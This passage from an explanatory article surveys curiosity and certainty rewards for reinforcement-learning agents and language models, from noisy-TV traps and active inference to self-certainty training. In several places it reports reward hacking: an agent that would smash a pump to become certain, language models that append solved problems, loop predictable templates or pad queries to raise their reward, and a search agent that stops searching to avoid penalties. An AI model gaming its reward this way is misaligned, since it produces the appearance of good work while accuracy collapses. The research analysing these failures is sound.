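Here $f_i(s,a)$ is network $i$'s prediction of what follows action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose five networks predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for the next picture, which gives a variance of 0.04. On the random screen, further training moves all five predictions towards 0.5, and the reward disappears. On the easy puzzle, the networks disagree until they have learned the sequence. *CIG* (2026) explains that, in general, the networks come to agree about noise but still differ where they haven't yet learned to generalise.

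Ensembles work less well when noise fills the screen. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an ensemble resisted the television in MiniGrid but not in Mario or Space Invaders, and that in Mario it did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs. Their explanation is that the estimate of what remains to be learned breaks down if the trap contains many new states. Ensembles can also give too little reward. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) note in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that the networks often converge on the same output too early. The agent then gets no reward for exploring something that none of the networks predicts well.

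### Why curiosity about a fixed fact runs out

Exact information gain has a property that surprise lacks: its expected total has a limit. Each step's expected gain is the expected fall in entropy, so adding up $n$ steps cancels every entropy but the first and last:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}_t] = H(b_0) - \mathbb{E}[H(b_n)] \;\le\; H(b_0)$$

Here $b_0$ is the agent's initial belief about the fixed fact and $b_n$ is its belief after $n$ observations. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the agent cannot expect to gain more information than its initial uncertainty. It can expect at most 8 bits from the easy puzzle, however long it watches. The limit applies to the average, so a single result can exceed it. For instance, the pump test yields 2.32 bits when it reveals a fault, although the program's initial entropy is only 0.72 bits.

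In the alarm example, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits, and Viteri and colleagues show that every policy eventually earns those 2 bits. An agent that skips the inspection either hears the alarm later or becomes more and more confident during a long silence that there is no alarm. The reward therefore gives a reason to inspect first only if the agent discounts later rewards.

If the unknown is a number with infinitely many digits, neither its initial entropy nor the total reward has a finite limit, but the agent earns reward more and more slowly. An agent that starts out considering every bias of a coin equally likely gains about 2.7 bits from the first 100 tosses and only about 3.3 more from the next 9,900, so it will eventually prefer almost any new puzzle to the coin.

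A changing world keeps supplying new information. Suppose a light behind a door switches on or off with a probability of 0.1 at each step. An agent that checks it every step gains 0.47 bits each time, because the light may have changed. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total gain is about 47 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a light that never changes. The random screen is an extreme case, since its picture is a new fact at every step. An agent rewarded for information about the *current state* of the world therefore has the noisy-TV problem again, and the limit protects it only if the reward counts information about *fixed rules*.

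A forgetful model has the same effect as a changing world. If the agent forgets the sequence of eight pictures while it works on something else, its uncertainty returns to 8 bits and it can earn those bits again. If there are two such puzzles and its model has room for only one, the agent could alternate between them forever. Neural networks do overwrite old learning when they train on new data. *Curiosity-Critic* warns that a reward computed only from the latest observation gives the agent no reason to prevent this.

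### Subtracting the randomness

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep prediction error but subtract an estimate of how much of it is noise. Their network predicts the next observation $\hat\mu$ and also how much each part of it will vary, $\hat\sigma_i^2$. The reward is

$$r = \lVert x_{t+1}-\hat\mu\rVert^2 - \lambda\sum_i\hat\sigma_i^2$$

On the random screen, the average squared error and the true variance are both 0.25, so with λ = 1 and an accurate variance estimate, the reward averages zero.

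The network learns the variance by minimising

$$\sum_i \frac{(x_i-\hat\mu_i)^2}{\hat\sigma_i^2} + \eta\sum_i\log\hat\sigma_i^2$$

The first term falls if the network raises its variance estimate where its errors are large. The second term stops it from raising the estimate everywhere. On the random screen, this expression is smallest when the estimated variance is 0.25/η, which is correct if η = 1. With η = 10, the agent subtracts only a tenth of the noise, so most of the reward for watching the screen remains.

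The results can depend heavily on this setting. In MiniGrid with η = 0.1, the agent found 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. With η = 1, it found 85 without the television but only 5 with it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to MiniGrid's sparse observations, which tend to keep the network from predicting variance. In Mario, the method worked with most settings, and when the television showed random pixels, it was the only method they tested that did not fail badly.

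They also found built-in noise in the Atari game Bank Heist, where banks reappear in random places whenever the player leaves the maze and dynamite explodes at unpredictable moments. An agent rewarded for prediction error in features like those of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module kept leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite. It stopped once they subtracted the estimated noise from the prediction error.

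However, the network estimates variance from its current errors, which include errors that more training would remove. If it predicts 0.5 on the easy puzzle and correctly estimates its squared error as 0.25, the reward there is also zero, and the agent may leave before it learns the sequence. On the hard puzzle the reward stays at zero, because the variance estimate counts errors caused by the network's lack of knowledge as noise.

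*Curiosity-Critic* tries to subtract from the reward the error that would remain after training. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the model's error just after the model has trained on an observation. The reward is the present error minus that prediction. The critic still overestimates this error at first. In the experiment, its estimate for learnable observations rose for roughly 500 steps before falling.

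That experiment used a grid of 900 cells, each of which showed a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The pattern was fixed in half of the cells and random at every visit in the other half. After 35,000 steps, these were the average errors on the learnable half, where lower is better:

| What the agent earned reward for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, using the pixels | 6.84 |
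| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step improvement in prediction | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND, using only the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

RND did much better when it used the agent's position, because it had only 900 positions to learn. But designers usually don't know in advance which part of the input is free of noise. Random movement did well partly because the grid had no walls, so the agent easily wandered into the learnable half. The comparison also left out ensembles, and no one has yet reported how the critic performs on complex images.

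Two other recent designs change the subtraction. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) rewards a robot for the logarithm of its error divided by the error it expected, partly because large movements cause large errors and would otherwise attract the robot. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) penalises randomness but removes the penalty if enough novelty lies a few steps ahead, so a noisy corridor doesn't necessarily deter an agent from exploring the rooms beyond it.

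### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues avoid estimating the noise by rewarding the agent for what remains unexplained after it learns how the chance event turned out. Suppose you bet that a die will show a six, and you lose. You couldn't have predicted the loss, but learning that the die showed a three fully explains it. If you didn't know the rules of the game, the loss would still be unexplained after you learned the roll.

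After each step, one network looks at the outcome and produces a code $z$, which should contain only its unpredictable part. Another network reconstructs the outcome from the earlier state $x_t$, the action $a_t$ and this code. The expected reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_{t+1} - f(x_t,a_t,z)\rVert^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z\mid x_t,a_t)}{p(z)}\right]$$

Without the second term, the code could be a copy of the outcome. Reconstruction would then be perfect everywhere, and the agent would never be curious. The second term is positive if the state and action help to predict the code, so it penalises a code that contains anything the agent could have foreseen.

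On the random screen, the code records the coin toss, so the network reconstructs the picture perfectly and the reward disappears. On the easy puzzle, the previous pictures determine the next one, so the code must not reveal it. The agent therefore earns a reward until the reconstructing network has learned the sequence.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that, with a suitable λ, the reward is never smaller than the gap between the world and the agent's model of it, and that it falls to zero when the networks are as good as possible. The second result assumes that the networks can represent the world's rules, which doesn't hold for the hard puzzle. If the code records the picture, it contains something that the earlier pictures determine, so the formula gives a positive reward forever. In practice, another network has to detect that connection. If it can't learn the generator either, the code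 looks random and the reward disappears. If it could detect the connection but the reconstructing network still couldn't use it, the agent would stay with a puzzle it cannot solve.

This method was tested by adding it to BYOL-Explore, a strong agent rewarded for prediction error. In a maze with four moving blocks, the original agent hardly got past the first two when the blocks moved at random, while the hindsight agent explored the whole maze. In another version, standing still filled the view with random pixels. The original agent stood still endlessly and RND did much worse than before, but the hindsight agent explored as well as it had without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge with randomly repeated actions and no game reward, the original agent made almost no progress, while the hindsight agent explored most of the rooms. Each of these results comes from three runs. The hindsight agent also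 did better in most games in a broader test on ten Atari games, but that test used only one run per game.

### Learning progress

Learning progress is the rate at which the agent's prediction error falls. It appeals to designers as a reward because noise and puzzles beyond the agent's reach should both yield nothing, without the agent having to tell them apart. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement, and he later generalised the idea to *compression progress*. An agent that learns a better model can describe the same history in fewer bits, and its reward is the number of bits saved. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner applied learning progress to robots, which tracked how fast their errors fell in different kinds of situation and chose those where they were improving fastest.

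The simplest way to measure improvement is to compare the error on an observation before and after the model trains on it. This can reward noise, because training on a picture moves the model's guess towards that picture even if the picture is random. Suppose the guess for the random screen is 0.5, the picture is a 1, and one training step moves the guess to 0.6. The squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the agent receives a reward of 0.09 even though it has learned nothing. This bias may help explain why one-step improvement did worse than random movement in the grid experiment. *Curiosity-Critic* instead attributes the result to the unreliability of judging improvement from a single observation.

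*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) presents Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), a method designed to measure improvement more reliably. The paper defines the noisy-TV problem by writing each observation as $o' = g(s',a) + \epsilon$, where $g(s',a)$ depends on the new state and the action, and $\epsilon$ is noise unrelated to how the environment works. The problem arises when $\epsilon$ is large enough to dominate what the agent sees, whether the screen is already on or the agent turns it on.

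LPM uses a *dynamics model* that predicts the next observation and an *error model* that predicts how wrong the previous version of the dynamics model would have been. It works as follows:

1. The agent acts, observes the result and computes $\varepsilon_t$, the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error.
2. It stores the observation in a large buffer and the error in a short queue of recent errors.
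3. Its curiosity reward is the error model's prediction minus the current error, or zero if the queue is not yet full:

$$r_t = g_\phi(o_t,a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

4. The agent adds this reward, times a weight, to any reward from the task and updates its policy.
5. After every $N$ steps, the dynamics model trains on the buffer and the error model on the queue. The errors in the queue came from the dynamics model before this update, so the error model always describes an earlier version.

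The agent computes each error before the dynamics model trains on that observation, which avoids the bias in the simpler method. On the random screen and the hard puzzle, the old and new models are equally wrong, so the reward averages zero. If the mean squared error on the easy puzzle falls from 0.25 to 0.20, the reward is ln(0.25/0.20), or about 0.22.

The logarithm also means that a fall in error from 0.0025 to 0.0020 earns a reward of 0.22. An agent could keep collecting rewards for tiny improvements to predictions that are already almost perfect, so LPM's total reward is not limited in the way that total information gain is.

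Hou and colleagues call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but their theorem shows only that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. A reward can satisfy both conditions and still rise when information gain falls. The proof also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere. It averages the old error over all the models the agent considered possible, while the algorithm has only one old model and averages over recent observations.

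The experiments are therefore more important than the theorem. In a test with handwritten digits, one kind of image always led to the same image and another kind led to a random one. LPM's reward fell to zero for both kinds after about 150 training steps. The method that subtracts estimated variance took about 400 steps, and for part of that time it gave more reward for the random kind. A recent episodic-memory method continued to give more reward for the random kind.

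In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM visited 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still produced random photographs, more than any other method. Without noise, the episodic method did slightly better. Averaged over all three conditions, LPM visited 7.6% more places than the next-best method.

The largest differences came from a version of MountainCar, a simulated car in a valley, where an extra control could replace the agent's observation with random numbers. The figures are the share of the car's possible positions and speeds that the agent reached, averaged over five runs:

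| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Episodic memory (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Distance-based novelty (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but four other methods explored more than LPM when there was no noise. LPM's 6-point lead over the ensemble is smaller than the 14.6-point standard deviation across its own runs. The variance-subtracting method did badly even without noise, so its settings may not have suited the task.

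Hou and colleagues tested LPM on three Atari games, each with and without an action that produced random photographs, and report that it scored highest in four of the six conditions. The photographs lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and barely changed it in Ms. Pac-Man. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM made meaningful progress within 20 million steps, whereas RND needed about 50 million. Hou and colleagues did not compare LPM with the hindsight method or with a learned critic, so nobody yet knows which of these newer methods is best.

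Noise tests don't reveal that learning-progress rewards can fail on problems that show no improvement for a long time and then suddenly become easy. If the agent sees no progress in its first thousand attempts, it has no reason to make the attempt that would have succeeded. Forgetting is also a problem, because the agent could earn reward for relearning a puzzle. To cancel this gain, the agent should lose reward when it returns to a puzzle that its dynamics model got worse at while it was away. But that requires the error model to keep a record of how accurate the old predictions were, and in the maze its queue held only the last 100 errors.

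A 2021 study that inspired Hou and colleagues found that people monitor their learning progress when they choose what to explore. Other animals may not do this. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 intrinsic rewards, including RND, ensemble disagreement and a form of learning progress. A reward for developing a varied set of distinguishable behaviours produced the best match to real flies.

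### Learnable facts that don't matter

An agent that ignores noise perfectly can still waste time learning useless facts. For example, a maze might contain 1,000 posters, each with a fixed serial number that carries 10 bits. Because the numbers never change, they aren't noise, and a large enough model can learn all 10,000 bits. An agent rewarded for information gain gets as much reward for learning them as for learning a 10,000-bit map of the maze, even though only the map helps it find the exit.

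Noise-resistant agents in real games also do things that have little to do with the task. Once the RND agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the game reward it knew how to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest this may be because dangerous situations are hard to reach, so the agent has experienced them less often than safe ones. In Bank Heist, where the goal is to rob banks, an agent that subtracted estimated noise discovered that the police don't chase players who don't rob any, so it explored the maze instead.

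Resistance to noise can also make an agent undervalue facts that matter. Whether today's pump is faulty may depend on chance, so checking it teaches the agent nothing about how pumps work in general. A reward for learning general rules will not encourage the check, however much depends on it. In the Mario and Space Invaders tests, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set λ to 2, which subtracts the estimated noise twice. With this setting and an accurate variance estimate, an agent loses 0.25 on average each time it looks at the random screen. If the screen showed something useful, such as which of two doors was open that day, the agent would still avoid looking unless the task reward made up for the loss.

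## What happens when an agent is rewarded for being certain?

An agent that earns reward for certainty can get it by finding out what state the world is in, or by putting the world into a state it can be sure of. Suppose the program at the water plant is no longer rewarded for keeping the water flowing, and instead earns Araya and colleagues' entropy-based reward at each step. This reward is 0.28 points at the program's present belief and 1 point at certainty. The perfect test would earn it the full point, but so would smashing the pump, because the program would then be sure that the pump was faulty. If it loses any points for testing and none for smashing the pump, it should smash the pump.

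Rewarding information gain removes this incentive if the designer compares the agent's belief after an observation with its prediction just before the observation, when the agent already knows what it has done. The agent then earns nothing for looking at a pump it has just smashed. If the designer instead subtracts the entropy after the step from the entropy before it, the agent earns 0.72 bits for smashing the pump, the same as it earns on average for running the test.

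### The dark-room problem

Active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of brain and behaviour, holds that living things act to keep their surprise low. Surprise is defined as it is for curious agents, but with a natural logarithm, $-\ln p$, so the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. The standard objection is that such a creature should find a dark, silent room and stay there until it starves. This is the reverse of the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for surprise keeps watching random noise.

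Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what the creature expects, and animals do not expect to sit in the dark without food. Suppose an animal expects to find food with probability 0.9 whenever it looks. In a dark room with no food, each look brings $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$ nats of surprise. In a kitchen that has food half the time, each look brings an average of 1.20 nats, so the animal goes to the kitchen.

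The reply works only because 0.9 represents what the animal wants rather than a real forecast. An honest forecaster would lower the figure after a few looks around an empty room, but the animal keeps it fixed. The theory has therefore put the animal's goals into its predictions. An agent that was raised in a dark room and learned all its expectations from experience would come to expect darkness and have no reason to leave.

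Later versions of the theory add a separate reason to look around. The agent compares plans by their *expected free energy*, and chooses the plan $\pi$ with the lowest:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{getting what it prefers}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid \pi)\big)\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}$$

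Here $\tilde p(o)$ is high for the observations that the agent prefers, $q(s\mid\pi)$ is its prediction of the hidden state under the plan, and $q(s\mid o,\pi)$ is its belief after the observation. If food is equally likely to be in either of two cupboards and a note shows which, reading the note is worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats, in addition to the value of any food the agent then finds. The agent learns nothing by sitting in the dark. The second term compares the agent's belief after the observation with $q(s\mid\pi)$, which already takes its own actions into account, so it doesn't reward the agent for smashing a pump. But it does reward information about the current state of the world, which the random screen from the last section supplies forever.

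Wei's *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) explains why an agent that seeks food should also get a bonus for information. It compares these agents with ideal reward-maximising ones and finds that expected free energy approximates the best policy because the bonus stands in for the value of information. In the pump example, a planner that compares fixed lists of actions scores "test, then run" at 4 points, the same as "run", and "test, then replace" at 2. It gives the test no value, because the test's 4.4 points come from choosing an action after seeing the result. An information bonus makes this planner take the test.

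However, the bonus can differ greatly from what the information is worth. The test yields 0.5 nats. If each nat earns one point, the planner will refuse to give up 1 point for a test worth 4.4 points, but it will give up as much as half a point to test a pump it can't replace. The agents that Cooper and Velasquez study already plan to use what they learn, so the bonus makes them seek slightly too much information rather than far too little.

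### Training a model on its own confidence

All these agents update their beliefs by a fixed rule. A language model in training does not, because training changes the probabilities themselves.

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by rewarding answers that match an answer key. Where there is no key, some researchers have used the model's confidence instead. The usual measure is *self-certainty*, which is the average distance of the model's probabilities from a uniform distribution:

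$$\text{self-certainty}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v\in V}\ln\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

where $y$ is a response of $|y|$ tokens, $V$ is the vocabulary, $U$ gives every token the same probability and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. A close relative is the negative of the average *token entropy*:

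$$r(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H(p_t)$$

where $H(p_t)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities at position $t$, in nats.

A vocabulary of only four tokens shows how the two measures differ:

| Probabilities | Token entropy (nats) | Self-certainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
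| 0.49999, 0.49999, 0.00001, 0.00001 | 0.69 | 4.72 |

The last row has by far the highest self-certainty, even though the model gives two tokens equal probability. The score depends mostly on how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are, and it has no upper limit.

Both rewards are convex in the probabilities, so by the curvature rule a Bayesian agent that received them would seek evidence. But these probabilities describe the model's own next token, not whether its answer is right, and the model uses them to choose that token. It can therefore become more certain by writing something predictable.

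*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, May 2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as its only reward. The model writes seven responses to each problem, and training makes those with above-average self-certainty scores more likely and the others less likely. The algorithm divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the scores, so scores of 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 have the same effect on training as scores of 10, 20 and 30.

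Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on a set of 7,500 competition maths problems without showing it any answers. For comparison, they trained another copy with the answer key:

| Test | Before training | Intuitor | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
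| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 34.1% |

Confidence can work as a reward because it is initially a reasonable indicator of correctness. Models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar questions, and Zhao and colleagues found that even after training, the model's correct answers had higher self-certainty than its incorrect ones.

Zhao and colleagues also saw the reward fail in one run, where a frozen copy of the original model scored the responses. Near the 100th update, the model began appending a second, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text was easy to predict, so it raised the average score, while accuracy on the real problem collapsed. Training stayed stable when the model being trained scored its own responses, and the team concluded that an up-to-date scorer prevents this kind of exploitation. Later experiments with up-to-date scorers have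 not supported that conclusion.

### When the gains reverse

A month later Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several models on self-certainty, token entropy and the probability of the whole response. Most of the base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, improved for about 20 steps and then got worse. Under self-certainty, Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH500 rose from 52.4% to 58.3% after 20 steps, then fell to 45.4% by step 80.

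Even the early gain was not what it seemed. Zhang and colleagues sorted about 500 of this model's responses by whether the answer was right and whether it appeared in the required format:

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, any format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

(The paper gives the last total of right answers as 235, apparently because two columns were swapped, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.) The model solved no more problems at step 20 than at the start. It had learned to stop checking and put its answer in the box before it ran out of space. That is a real but one-time improvement for a model that keeps rechecking its answers.

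Zhang and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on how uncertain the model is at the start. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-3B started with less than half the base model's entropy, and it got worse from the first measurement, with its score falling from 63.6% to 49.6% over 80 steps. When they blended the weights of the two versions, a blend with 15% of the instruction-trained model still improved, but one with 20% hardly did.

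One model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, kept improving throughout, from 53.2% to 67.0% on MATH500. It had already trained on a lot of mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues think this knowledge let it reason well with less hesitation. Their explanation makes sense if confidence and correctness stay aligned for longer in a model that is usually right, but a single model is weak evidence.

In the other models, hesitation seems to have been useful. Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" come at points where the model is unsure what to write next, so a reward for certainty discourages them. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell by more than a third. In one answer after 80 steps of entropy training, the model correctly reduced a long polynomial to 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x, but then gave the sum as −5x instead of −13x and stopped without checking it.

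Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained for longer in *Two is better than one*. With self-certainty as the only reward, the token entropy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 2.4 to 0.08 nats in 60 steps, and its responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. One test question was to add up the ages of a boy of 8, a brother twice as old and a sister 25% younger. The trained model wrote that it would proceed step by step and that step 1 was to find the brother's age, then repeated both statements. It never gave an answer. This text earns a high reward because, after a few hundred similar openings, every word of it is predictable.

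Accuracy on GSM8K fell to zero in the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The largest reached zero first, scoring zero from step 100 onwards. A newer model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had lost only about a fifth of its peak accuracy by step 200. All four models kept at least 94% of their peak accuracy when trained with an answer key.

In October 2026 Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, put the reward and the accuracy side by side. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor:

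| | Step 30 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 55.03 | 61.54 |
| Token entropy | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Accuracy on held-out maths problems | 73.43% | 0% |

Llama-3.2-3B, from a different developer, went the same way. Its self-certainty rose from 33.29 to 35.98 as its accuracy fell to zero.

A model can also become more certain by writing a longer answer. Lu and colleagues asked a model for the sum of the proper divisors of 284, and then for the sum of the proper divisors of that result. At its best point in training, the model answered correctly, with a self-certainty of 93.74. After further training, it wrote a longer answer. It worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 off its list of divisors and then repeatedly checked the faulty list. Its self-certainty rose to 101.60. A repeated list is easy to predict, so checking that only restates the mistake earns more reward than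 checking that might find it.

### The update changes the belief, not the evidence

The extra training didn't change the divisors of 284 or give the model any new information about them. The pump program, which updates by Bayes' rule, can't become more certain without testing the pump or doing something to it. A language model that trains on its own certainty can become more certain without new evidence, because the reward changes the parameters that produce its probabilities. In the earlier split of a belief reward into drift and curvature, all of the gain is drift. The people in Brunnermeier and Parker's model can also change their beliefs without new evidence. A *delusion box*, an imaginary device that shows an agent whatever it would like to see, has a similar effect, but it works by corrupting the evidence.

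Zhang and colleagues show the effect in a simplified model that has a separate adjustable score for each token. If training raises self-certainty directly, with learning rate $\eta$, the score of token $v$ changes by

$$\Delta\theta_v = \eta\left(p(v) - \frac{1}{|V|}\right)$$

In the four-token vocabulary, a token with a probability of 0.7 gains $0.45\eta$ and each token at 0.1 loses $0.15\eta$. The formula makes the likely token likelier whether or not it is correct. However, Intuitor selects among whole responses instead of adjusting the probabilities directly, and Zhao and colleagues report that the direct method fails much sooner. So the proof doesn't explain why Intuitor helps first and harms later.

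Lu and colleagues built a toy example that does explain it. A model answers a question by choosing one of three first tokens. The usual choice is wrong, and the model is unsure of what to write after it. The correct choice is less common, but the model is more confident about what follows. The third choice is wrong and very rare, and the model is most confident of all about what follows it. Training gradually favours the choices with more confident continuations:

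| | Usual mistake | Correct answer | Confident mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| When accuracy peaks | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Much later | under 1% | 11% | 88% |

At first, the correct answer mostly replaces the unsure mistake, so accuracy rises. But the confident mistake grows faster throughout, and once it is common enough, it displaces the correct answer too. Expected self-certainty keeps rising while accuracy falls to zero. The example has only two tokens and hand-picked numbers, so it shows that accuracy can rise and then fall this way, but not that it does in real models. It does suggest that an early rise in accuracy is poor evidence that the reward is safe to keep using.

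Designers can delay the collapse without an answer key. Joarder and colleagues add a second reward for agreement, which depends on how many of the sampled responses reach the same final answer. A looping template has no final answer, so it earns none of this reward. But a model can earn the agreement reward by giving the same answer to every question. When agreement was the only reward, accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 71.8% to zero within 20 steps, and the responses became longer and more random. With both rewards, the collapse came at about step 240. Adding a penalty on the roughly 2% of tokens most responsible for the loss of entropy preserved at least 89% of peak accuracy to the end of training. Each result comes from a single run.

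Lu and colleagues still use only self-certainty, but more selectively. They rank the tokens in each response from most to least certain and compare responses at ten levels of the ranking. One response beats another if it is more certain at eight or more levels, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. Responses shorter than 550 tokens don't count, which excludes short templates. The final models did better on average than the best versions from Intuitor. Simpler changes failed. When Lu and colleagues just rewarded the two most certain responses out of eight, accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%.

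Both methods make false certainty harder to reach, but neither checks whether the certainty is justified. Lu and colleagues' training runs lasted 115 steps and Joarder and colleagues' lasted at most 340, so the same collapse may still occur in longer runs.

### Rewards tied to outside evidence

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey the rewards that developers use for reasoning models and observe that a reward becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. Search agents, which are language models that can look things up before they answer, can gather such evidence. A designer can reward them for how a search changes their beliefs.

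Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, reward each search for how much it raises the model's belief in the correct answer $a^*$, compared with documents that the model retrieved for other questions:

$$\text{gain} = \ln p(a^*\mid \text{retrieved documents}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln p(a^*\mid \text{random documents}_j)$$

One training question asks for the father of the founder of experimental psychology. The log-probability of the correct name was −1.82 per token with the retrieved page and −3.54 with random pages. The search therefore produced a gain of 1.72 nats per token. Comparing the two guards against general overconfidence, because if training makes the model surer of an answer whatever it reads, both log-probabilities rise and the gain stays the same.

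With this reward, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 43.0% of questions correctly across seven tests, compared with 40.3% without it. But a bad search can have a negative gain, and when Liang and colleagues applied the full penalty, the model searched less and less, because not searching avoided every penalty. Its score fell to 39.1%. They had meant to reward the model for gaining information, but accidentally trained it to avoid information. Reducing the penalties to a tenth solved the problem, and worked better than removing them altogether.

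The gain can also be negative for a sensible search. To find out when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the model ran a reasonable query and got a page that mentioned both 1887 and 1889. It already had the correct answer, 1889, and the extra date slightly lowered its confidence, for a gain of −0.24. Liang and colleagues therefore ignore any gain between −0.5 and 0.5. They also divide the bonus by the length of the query, because otherwise the model padded its queries, which raised the bonus.

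Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, apply a similar idea to the game of 20 Questions. After each reply, they measure the probability $b_t$ that the model gives to the secret word. The reward for turn $t$ includes

$$\lambda\,\max\!\left(\ln\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},\,0\right)$$

along with a reward for guessing the word and small penalties for wasted turns. A question that raises the probability from 1% to 4% therefore contributes $1.39\lambda$, and one that lowers it costs nothing. A 4-billion-parameter model that trained this way won 33.7% of its games, compared with 24.4% for the same model when it earned no reward for its beliefs. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 670 billion parameters but no special training for the game, won 14.4%. The trained model also repeated itself less. The weight $\lambda$ had to be small, however, because training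 collapsed when the belief reward counted for too much.

Both methods need the correct answer during training, but a reward called *semantic information gain*, which researchers applied to search agents in February 2026, does not. The model answers the question several times before a search and several times after it. Answers with the same meaning are grouped together, and the reward is how much the entropy across the groups falls. If five of ten answers before the search give 1887 and the other five give 1889, the entropy is 1 bit. If all ten answers after the search give the same year, the reward is 1 bit, even if that year is wrong.

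So which of these rewards could still pay for unfounded confidence? Suppose there are two possible answers and a page moves the model from 50% to 90% on one of them. If the page is reliable, that answer is right 90% of the time. If the page is worthless, it is right half the time. The rewards, in nats, are as follows:

| Reward | If right | If wrong | Average, reliable page | Average, worthless page |
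|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Gain in log belief in the correct answer | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | −0.51 |
| The same, with losses cut to a tenth | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| The same, with losses ignored | 0.59 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

The first two rewards are equal on average for a model that trusts its sources exactly as much as they deserve, because the average gain in log belief then equals the expected fall in entropy. They differ when the trust is misplaced. A worthless page that the model trusts can lower entropy as much as a reliable one, so semantic information gain is the most vulnerable of the three methods to this problem. It rewards searches that return one-sided results, and training could also teach the model to agree with itself after any search. Because it uses retrieved text, it is still tied more closely to outside evidence than self-certainty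 is.

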